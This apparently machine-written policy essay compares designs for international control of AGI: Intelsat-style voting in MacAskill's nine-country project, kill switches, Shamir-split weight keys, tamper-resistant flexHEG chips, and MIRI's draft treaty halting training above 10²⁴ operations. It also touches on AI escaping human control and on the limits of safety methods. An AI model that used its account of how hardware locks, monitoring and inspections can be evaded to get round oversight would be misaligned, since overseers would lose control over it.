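Foreign governments may see even less difference between several American companies and one. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the more convincingly American companies warn of AI's military dangers, the more they strengthen the case for controls on China and give Beijing reason to see them as part of a national-security project. If Beijing already sees them that way, formally merging them might provoke it less than Forethought fears, but keeping them separate would do little to reassure it.

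Rival companies and rival states also protect different people. Independent companies, together with courts and a legislature, can help Americans resist an American president who tries to misuse AI. A Chinese developer can do little about that, however good its models are. For people abroad, a supplier that Washington does not control is more useful. When the June order cut off Anthropic's newest models, European officials could use one from OpenAI, but only because Washington had not cut that off too.

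## Intelsat for AGI: voting rules and technical locks for a small club

Washington's allies could also ask for a share in a single American-led project, under a treaty that gave them votes. Forethought's preferred precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States held most of the votes, but its allies could block some decisions. William MacAskill of Forethought has adapted Intelsat's rules to AGI and added technical locks, because a partner that broke an AGI treaty could do far more harm than one that seized a satellite.

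### How Intelsat shared control

In August 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements setting up Intelsat. Each signatory had as many votes as its quota, or percentage share, according to the British government's copy of the treaty, FCDO (1966). Negotiators based the quotas on telephone traffic, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains. They included domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which helped the United States because calls between Hawaii and the mainland counted. The United States started with 60.1%. New members would dilute everyone's share, but a cap on new members' votes guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%.

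Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European state had to agree. If members were deadlocked after 60 days, the 12.5% requirement fell to 8.5% for some of these decisions, such as budgets, contracts and launches. The United States could then go ahead with those three allies over European objections. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

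COMSAT, a private American company that Congress had set up in 1962, managed the system. Half its shares were for communications companies and half for the public, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT acted for Intelsat in the standard agreements that allotted satellite capacity to users, according to *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969). Because COMSAT also represented the United States in Intelsat, the largest voter's representative managed the system, although the company put the development work out to competitive tender.

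The United States shared control although no ally had forced it to. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system and realised they lacked the technology. But President Kennedy wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union in space, and imposing a system on other countries would have been poor propaganda. The United States also needed foreign governments to allow ground stations on their soil, and to agree on radio frequencies in a body where every country had one vote. The likely alternative to shared control was a network owned by AT&T, the dominant American phone company, which would have served mainly rich countries.

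The interim agreements let the United States make the early choices, such as what kind of satellite to use, while its lead was largest. In return it promised to renegotiate. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share of the votes at 40%, took management away from COMSAT after a transition and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. By then Intelsat had worldwide coverage, completed in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing, so the United States already had most of what it wanted.

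MacAskill's plan copies this timetable. Members would replace the first treaty within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But this time the bargaining might well favor the United States. In 1964 everyone expected the allies to catch up in satellites, whereas a country with AGI might pull further ahead. Forethought concedes that the United States would then be less willing to trade away its later influence. The allies would be safer if the first treaty set the terms of the second.

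### MacAskill's plan

MacAskill set out the design in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, January 2026). It would have nine founding members. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share secret intelligence. The chip industry depends on the other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan would not be a founder, despite its chip factories, because leaving it out would make it easier for China to join later.

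The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Members would need its permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and would have to show that the model was not learning to automate AI research. That threshold is ten times the one in the Diffusion Rule, and 100,000 H100 chips would take about 290 days to reach it. MacAskill wants the resulting monopoly because a developer with no close rival could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment without losing its lead.

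Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they observed the training limit and did not attack its members. These countries could buy access to some of the project's models, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing. Countries that lost this status would lose all AI-related trade.

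The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and priority access to scarce chips. If it hesitated, the other founders could threaten to withhold chip-making machines or sell them to China. MacAskill thinks these threats need not be very credible, since the plan requires so little of the United States. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the core idea as giving other countries a real say over only a few decisions.

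The value of sharing costs depends on how expensive AI becomes. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which would make the smaller founders' 15% share $150 billion. Abecassis and colleagues project a much lower cost, which the United States or a single large company could easily pay alone.

### Counting the votes

Forethought argues that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government if AI progress were fast and sustained enough. Its voting rules would then matter to everyone.

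The United States would hold 52% of the project's equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half of it in equal portions and half in proportion to population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies could not vote.

Washington could therefore take most decisions alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include setting limits on the AI's values, deploying a model, releasing its weights, judging whether a country is in good standing and amending the treaty. If all the equity carried votes, Washington would need another 14.7 percentage points to reach two-thirds. The nine founders together hold 67%, just over the threshold. If the other eight split their 15% evenly and any one of them refused, the founders would have only 65.1% and would need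 votes from a non-founder.

The result changes if some of the equity has no vote. If the 23% is unsold or held only by companies, and members count only voting shares, Washington has 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, and can take major decisions alone as well. The 10% might not carry votes either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the extra benefits of membership.

| Who holds the 23% | Does the 10% vote? | American share of votes | Equity Washington still needs for two-thirds |
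|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| Countries | No | 57.8% | 8 points |
| Nobody, or only companies | Yes | 67.5% | None |
| Nobody, or only companies | No | 77.6% | None |

Washington would lose its two-thirds once countries bought slightly more than 1% of the equity in the third case, or more than 11% in the fourth.

MacAskill proposes a second safeguard that doesn't depend on how votes are counted. Two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, must also agree to any major decision. Washington would need five partners, and any four founders could block a decision. But this rule appears only in the body of Forethought's proposal. The draft treaty in the appendix requires two-thirds of the votes and does not require the founders' consent. If governments signed that text and Washington had 67.5% of the votes, it could amend the treaty by itself. MacAskill describes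 the draft as a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong, so the omission may be an oversight, but the allies' main protection depends on whether the treaty includes the rule.

Intelsat avoided the problem by requiring the American votes plus 12.5%, so the United States could never reach the threshold alone. The two rules are otherwise about equally demanding. Each requires the United States to win about 31% of the votes it does not hold, assuming all of the AGI project's equity carries voting rights.

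The list of major decisions also omits starting a larger training run and letting a model do AI research inside the project, although these steps could set off an intelligence explosion. A general policy on scaling up AI safely, which would need two-thirds of the votes, could cover both. If it did not, Washington could take either step alone.

### Off switches and divided keys

A member with a strong enough military can ignore a vote, so MacAskill would put half the project's computing power in the United States and half in other founding countries. He would also give the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches. *Taking control* (2023) had already proposed an emergency switch for a multinational AGI consortium.

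If any one leader can shut the project down, so can anyone who blackmails that leader or hacks the switch. If each of nine founders' switches had a 1% chance of being misused in a given year, the chance of at least one misuse would be about 8.6%. Requiring three founders to act together would reduce that risk, but a host planning to seize the project would then need to delay or intimidate fewer founders to prevent a shutdown.

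MacAskill also doubts that the United States would accept the switches. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own chips.

The second lock protects the model itself. The project would encrypt the weights and divide the means of unlocking them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate. MacAskill suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, an established method that relies on simple geometry. Suppose the secret key is 7, and two of three countries should be able to recover it:

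1. Choose a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*.
2. Give each country one point on the line: (1, 10) to Canada, (2, 13) to Japan and (3, 16) to Germany.
3. Any two countries can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. A country with one point learns nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere.

To require six countries, the project would choose a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems use very large whole numbers, but the principle is the same.

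Under the rule of six, six of the other eight founders could unlock the model without the United States, even though they could never outvote it. Requiring two keys would solve this problem. The United States would hold one, and any five of the other eight founders could rebuild the second, so unlocking the model would take the United States and at least five partners.

Dividing the key among the founders protects the model's weights in storage. To run the model, however, the founders have to reassemble the key, and the chips then hold the weights in usable form. A host with guards around the building and engineers inside it could try to copy them. The lock's security therefore depends on how well the chips protect the weights from whoever physically controls the hardware.

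### Chips that enforce an agreement

Researchers have proposed such chips under the name flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a case with a second processor. This processor sits between the chip and the outside world. It reads the data and instructions that pass through, encrypts whatever leaves and can sign statements about what the chip has done. If someone tries to open the case, a separate mechanism erases the secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip.

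The second processor could also enforce rules, for instance by refusing to train a model above a certain size unless it passed safety tests. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a group of states would all have to sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without a current version would stop working. Washington could not cancel its partners' rights with a letter, as it did to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. But one state could stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. Aarne and Petrie suggest always letting chips run small jobs and models that the group has already approved.

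The same hardware could protect countries outside the project. A developer could place a model on another country's flexHEG chips and be unable to take it back. That country could use the model privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards. With this arrangement, European officials would have kept their access to Anthropic's models in June.

Most of this technology does not exist yet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) "conceptual" and recommends working in parallel on simpler locks, such as chips that need a licence to run. Chip companies already sell confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and lets a chip prove some facts about its security. In April 2025 the version for AI chips did not yet work across several chips, which frontier models require, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation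 would. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) looks at ways to build on existing equipment, including changing firmware and reusing the processor that connects a server to its network. Petrie and colleagues think a very secure version could take several years.

Inspecting the chips would catch large-scale but not small-scale cheating. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If a factory had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If it had tampered with only one, the chance would be 0.1%, and that one device might be enough to steal a model.

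It would be worse if one state secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, because it could then refuse to sign any change to the rules and leave everyone else bound by them. Aarne and Petrie therefore lean towards chips that only report what they have done, so that if one side cheated, the others could stop complying at once.

Whether a government gains by cheating depends on how much it wants to win. Suppose it values the present balance of power at 1, winning a race for dominance at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. If cheating first gives it a 75% chance of winning, the expected value of cheating is 1.125 (0.75 × 1.5) as long as no catastrophe happens. A risk of catastrophe above 11% brings that value below 1, so the government should keep the agreement. Aarne and Petrie's own model gives a similar threshold, about 10%. But a president who valued victory at 3 would cheat unless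 the risk exceeded 56%.

### If the host seizes the project

Suppose the project has just trained a model that can do AI research, and an American president sends troops to its data centres in Texas. The other founders could use their kill switches, refuse to reassemble the key and stop supplying chip-making machines. If every lock held, the president would be left with an encrypted model and disabled chips.

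Some of the locks might fail. Troops could cut the connection to the switches before anyone abroad reacted, and the American engineers would still know how they had trained the model. Under the milder version of the plan, the president might keep the half of the computing power that is on American soil. Losing the other half would set the United States back by only about eight months, given estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed. An embargo on machines would take even longer to have an effect. As in Belfield's allied project, the partners would have the least leverage once the model was finished.

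A president might be able to shut foreign staff out of the project without using troops, by issuing an export-control order like the one of June 2026. American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes. A treaty could exempt the AGI project from such laws, but a later Congress might repeal the exemption.

MacAskill included the switches and divided weights to guard against this kind of American defection. He expects the United States to dominate AGI even without a treaty, through its companies or a national project, and the allies would then have no switches or votes. He also thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member fears domination by the others and will demand checks.

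This is a good reason for an ally to join if American dominance is the only alternative. It is a weaker reason to create the monopoly, because the plan also stops members from developing frontier AI outside the project. If the locks failed, the president would control the only frontier project in nine countries, with no rival company left to resist.

MacAskill has become more hesitant about the idea since he first wrote about it. Forethought gives two reasons: the gains from AI improving its own software may be fairly small, and ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. Either would reduce the need for a monopoly.

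### Reassuring rivals outside the club

China and other rivals might attack the project if they thought it would put them at America's mercy. Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* how the United States could convince them that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A promise is hard to believe because the penalty for breaking it, even if it looks large today, might be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich and strong, and because peaceful leaders might change their minds or lose office.

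Suppose domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government. Giving up 30 in advance as a peaceful gesture would not prove that a government is peaceful, because one that planned to attack later would also give up 30 to avoid a war now. A penalty imposed only after an attack could deter the government, but only if the penalty were at least 100. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be that large if no other country can punish it.

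Washington could take some modest steps soon, such as having developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Congress could also require consultation before a first strike and close the loopholes that let presidents delay notifying it of covert operations. Patell and Guest think several such measures together might be enough to reassure a rival that is unsure of America's abilities and intentions, though the measures would probably not reassure one that is certain of both.

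Three of their ideas are much more speculative. The United States could keep many of its chips abroad and use them remotely, so that the host country could destroy them if the United States broke its word. MacAskill's foreign data centres would allow this, though the United States might recapture the chips by force. It could also build weapons that work only in response to an attack, or install a mechanism that disables important American systems if it strikes first. Both would need software that can recognise a first strike and that neither side can fool.

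| Lock or promise | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Divided model weights | Methods for splitting a key | Keeping weights secret from the host while the model runs |
| Chips that enforce rules | Confidential computing, tamper-evident seals | Sealed chips whose rules several states control |
| Chips held abroad | Data centres in other countries | A duty to forfeit them after an attack |
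| Weapons that only defend | Locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear launches | Weapons that can tell who attacked first |
| Automatic punishment | A United Nations rule that could restore sanctions on Iran | Systems that disable themselves |

Patell and Guest's strategy is meant to prevent a war, so it gives the United States a reason to reassure countries that could start one. Nigeria could not start such a war, so it would have to rely on the broader promises about sovereignty.

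### Nine countries and everyone else

MacAskill admits that his list of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The nine founders have about 9% of the world's people and would own 67% of the project. If 150 countries were in good standing and Nigeria had 3% of their combined population, it would receive about 0.18% of the equity. The average founder other than the United States would receive ten times as much. Nigeria would also have no seat on the board, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment get one.

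The plan invites China to join and help pay for the project, but China would not have much more influence. Even if it bought the whole 23% and every country in good standing voted with it, they could not block the project, because the founders could outvote them by 67 to 33.

MacAskill argues in Forethought that this may be the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI, because the United States would not accept less influence. That may be true of the votes, but it does not justify every disadvantage for outsiders. An independent panel could decide whether a country was in good standing, so that the founders could not cut off its trade over an unrelated quarrel. Countries could also keep approved models on chips that the project could not switch off.

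### Safeguards inside the project

A national project could have strong internal controls without giving other countries a vote. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would legally bind the project. One model is the board that oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president appoints its members, the Senate confirms them, and no party can hold more than three of the five seats.

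Hastings-Woodhouse would require a supermajority of the AGI board to approve each large training run, the use of a new model inside the project and any expansion of what the model could access. MacAskill's list of major decisions has no such checkpoints, but he could adopt them. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let any member of the technical staff halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people.

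These controls address accidents better than abuse of power, which Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves aside. The project would have a plan for stopping an internal coup, possibly through emergency shutdowns or military intervention. That plan could stop a rogue manager, but not a president whom the military obeyed. MacAskill's locks would help most in this case, because the foreign governments that hold switches and parts of the key do not take orders from the president.

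However, the two designs conflict over security. To keep spies out, Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centres cut off from outside networks, which rules out a remote shutdown device. Chips with expiring licences would suit an isolated site better, if anyone can build them securely enough. Couriers could bring each renewal, and a host that seized the building could use the chips only until the current licence ran out, unless it broke the locks first.

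## A halt that also binds the leading states

MacAskill designed his votes, switches and divided keys to restrain whoever controls the most powerful AI. If nobody built that AI, there would be much less to restrain. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would bind the United States and China along with everyone else. The treaty would postpone superintelligence, for decades if necessary, because the researchers think nobody knows how to align it with human values.

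### What the draft would stop

The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. That is a hundredth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold, a thousandth of MacAskill's, and about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and better methods keep getting more out of the same computing power.

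| Training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it first | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | More than two years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned | More than ten weeks |

The table uses 16 H100s because that is the largest cluster anyone could keep outside a monitored building. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Member states would have 120 days to register larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and the smallest ones only after two years.

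Inspectors would have to watch the big sites constantly, because a data centre with 100,000 H100s could pass the limit in under three hours. They could measure a site's power use or install cameras. They could also slow the connections between chips, since training needs much more communication between chips than running a finished model does. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

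Limits on computing power would eventually stop working if researchers kept finding ways to train with less of it. The draft therefore restricts research on better general training methods, on training spread across many sites and on faster AI chips. Teaching or publishing the prohibited part of this research would also be illegal. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. They cite a 1946 American law that makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone creates it. It is unclear whether that law is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped the case that might have settled the question.

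### Two governments in charge

At first, only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council that governs the treaty. The council would set the budget, choose the head of the technical body that coordinates inspections, and amend the treaty. Either country could veto anything. The other members could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years, but they would have to follow whatever the two countries agreed. For example, a Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show inspectors its code and data and get written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors.

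The veto would also protect the two powers from their own rules. The council must agree unanimously to a short-notice inspection of a suspected secret site or to a finding that a state has broken the treaty. A suspected member doesn't have to recuse itself, so the United States could block an inspection in Texas and China could block one in Guizhou. Each would then rely on its own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned. Most other members would have neither a veto nor comparable intelligence agencies.

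States that refused to join would get almost no AI chips or chip-making machines. Members would also need permission to sell them other modern chips, such as those in phones. The holdouts could still rent monitored computing power abroad. If a holdout started a frontier project, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, then sabotage the project and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the superpowers threaten each other's projects in this way, whereas the MIRI draft would authorise any member to act against any state.

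The draft limits the use of force. An attack must be proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone. Nobody may annex territory or use the treaty as a pretext for changing a government. But the council would judge whether an attack met these conditions, so a finding against the United States or China would need that country's own vote.

The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Under its assumptions, 10²⁴ operations would take one H100 about 278,000 hours, which would cost about $560,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. A country outside the treaty could therefore become a target over a project that many universities could afford, even though a treaty normally cannot take away the rights of states that have not joined it.

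Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. The other members could probably enforce that against Malaysia, but could hardly do so against a nuclear power that owned most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures, such as kill switches that would let each superpower shut down the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

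### A halt compared with a club

| | A club that keeps developing | A halt under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets more powerful AI | Members | Nobody |
| Who has the strongest existing models | Their developers | Their developers |
| Lead over other countries | Can grow | Roughly frozen |
| Who controls inspections | Members inspect the excluded | The United States and China inspect everyone |
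| If the arrangement collapses | Members are further ahead | The leaders restart with most of the chips and expertise |

A halt would preserve the present ranking of countries. Latecomers could not legally train models to match those the leading companies already have, because those models exceed the new limit. The draft also gives members no right to use models that others trained. However, the draft would leave existing open-weight models in use, and the best of these are only about three months behind the closed models on sale to the public. For everyday work, most countries would be little worse off than the leaders.

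The best argument for a halt is that it would prevent the leading state from extending its lead. A lead of a few months becomes dangerous if the leader can use it to pull further ahead. A government that controlled the inspections could still bully other countries, but it would have to do so without superintelligence. People who worry about mass unemployment or war could also support a halt without believing that AI will escape human control.

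Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They reply that on the present course a private company will probably build superintelligence, and that perhaps one to ten people would then control it. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near and its developers can control it. It is weaker if superintelligence is fifty years away, because people would then live under the monitoring for decades before the danger was close.

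A long halt would also delay any benefits of more capable general models, such as new medicines. The technical body could permit larger training runs for medicine or self-driving cars, but not for a general research assistant. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its technological lead, that investors would lose money and that inspections might expose secrets.

The danger of leaks gives governments a reason to keep inspectors out. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that inspectors can count stored explosives without making them less useful, but cyber weapons get nearly all their value from secrecy. An intelligence agency would therefore resist letting foreigners into its data centres. The draft allows lighter checks at such sites, which is sensible, but a government could use them to hide a secret programme. Whistleblowers might expose such a programme, and the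 draft promises them asylum.

It is also unclear when the halt would end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems. Both superpowers would have to agree to raise the limits, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely, and the one that expected to lose a renewed race would have good reason to.

### How a halt could become unenforceable

Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, describes in *The Closing Window* (August 2026) several developments that could make such a halt impossible if governments wait.

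One obstacle to such a halt is the spread of chips that nobody can trace. Smuggled chips leave few sales records, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have already brought the equivalent of 100,000 to a million H100s into China. Governments that expected a ban might also stockpile chips, or refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres.

Distributed training, which links many small sites over ordinary networks, would make untraced chips more useful. Suppose someone divided 100,000 H100s into 6,250 groups of 16. Linking them for training would be illegal, but no site would have an inspector. Even at 1% of a normal data centre's efficiency, the network would pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about twelve days. Governments could respond by lowering the permitted cluster size, which would mean inspecting many more people, or by having internet providers look for suspicious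 traffic.

Better methods would also weaken the limit. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Unless the research ban worked, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the limit in about four years at the slow rate and just over one year at the fast rate.

The hardest problem would be a dangerous model that already existed. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 chips or more, but a handful can run it, and the weights of a leading open model take up only about a terabyte. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Both MIRI papers let people keep using existing models only because they assume those models are not dangerous enough to need controls. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a catastrophic one. AI now does a growing share of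 AI research, so that assumption is less secure than when MIRI wrote the draft. If it is wrong, inspectors would have to check what people run on quite small clusters as well as what they train.

Political changes could also remove the chance to agree a halt. One led by Washington and Beijing depends on each getting its allies to join. That would be harder if more countries developed frontier AI or stopped following either power, and a war between the two could end negotiations. Barnett thinks governments could reverse a refusal to accept inspectors, but would find it difficult to undo geopolitical shifts or the spread of chips, and almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress or the creation of a dangerous model.

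Barnett wants governments to prepare now because nobody can tell where the point of no return lies. The weakness of this argument is that someone could make it in any year, and ownership of AI chips has been getting more concentrated. Barnett answers that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total, because a project that needs 100,000 chips doesn't become harder when Microsoft buys another million.

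Preparing for a halt could also concentrate power further. Barnett would restrict how many chips small buyers can purchase, have them rent computing power from large cloud companies, and keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. These measures resemble the Diffusion Rule and would benefit many of the same companies. If the halt never came, they would have tightened a two-tier regime without limiting the states at the top.

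### What earlier arms control shows

Emery-Xu and colleagues found "no clear example" of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for nearly every article of their draft, so their list is a good place to look for an exception.

| Agreement | What the powers gave up | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Dozens of large warships | Cruisers, submarines, aircraft |
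| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Nationwide missile defences | The threat of retaliation |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Land-based missiles of medium range | Missiles on ships and aircraft, and longer-range ones |
| START I, 1991 | More than 4,000 nuclear warheads each | Up to 6,000 warheads each |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons | Conventional and, for some, nuclear weapons |

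The 1972 treaty comes closest to an exception, since only the missile defences it limited could shoot down a missile. But those defences worked badly at the time, and each side could still deter an attack by threatening to strike back, so the finding holds. Having substitutes did not make the agreements permanent. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and the United States left the 1972 treaty in 2002 and the 1987 treaty in 2019.

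The record on inspection is more encouraging. Emery-Xu and colleagues say great powers have not accepted inspections as invasive as those the nuclear agency carries out in smaller states. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hundreds of on-site inspections under START I, despite their deep distrust of each other. The 1987 treaty let inspectors stand at the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying the vehicles that left. But they could not go inside, and they were looking for objects the size of a missile, whereas AI inspectors would need to enter data centres and read code. Both sides would at least have to open their facilities to inspection at the same time, which the Baruch Plan did not offer.

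Whether this history applies depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence. A government that thinks it could control a superintelligence would be giving up the most valuable weapon in history, and no precedent suggests that it would do so. A government that thinks a superintelligence would kill everyone, including its makers, loses nothing by not building it and needs no substitute. A halt is therefore more likely if alignment looks hopeless, and becomes less likely whenever a company appears to make progress on alignment.

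### Where governments stand

No government had adopted a halt of this kind by early December 2026. Tens of thousands of people signed a call for one in late 2025, but Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept the necessary inspections today. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but they see no sign yet that China is set on racing to superintelligence, which leaves some room for negotiation. Trump and Xi also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents. This resembles an early step in the six-stage path that Scher and colleagues sketch towards their treaty, though a cap on training comes much later.

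Britain wants a much weaker international agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree to always keep humans in control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He hopes to reach a deal in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

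*UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proposed deal, known as the Manchester Compact, covers people's ability to intervene, incident reporting and outside safety checks. None of these would stop a company from training a larger model. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker since September. The G20 has one advantage over MIRI's two-member council, which is that India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa would take part. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so the compact cannot include demands on the leading states that Washington or Beijing rejects.
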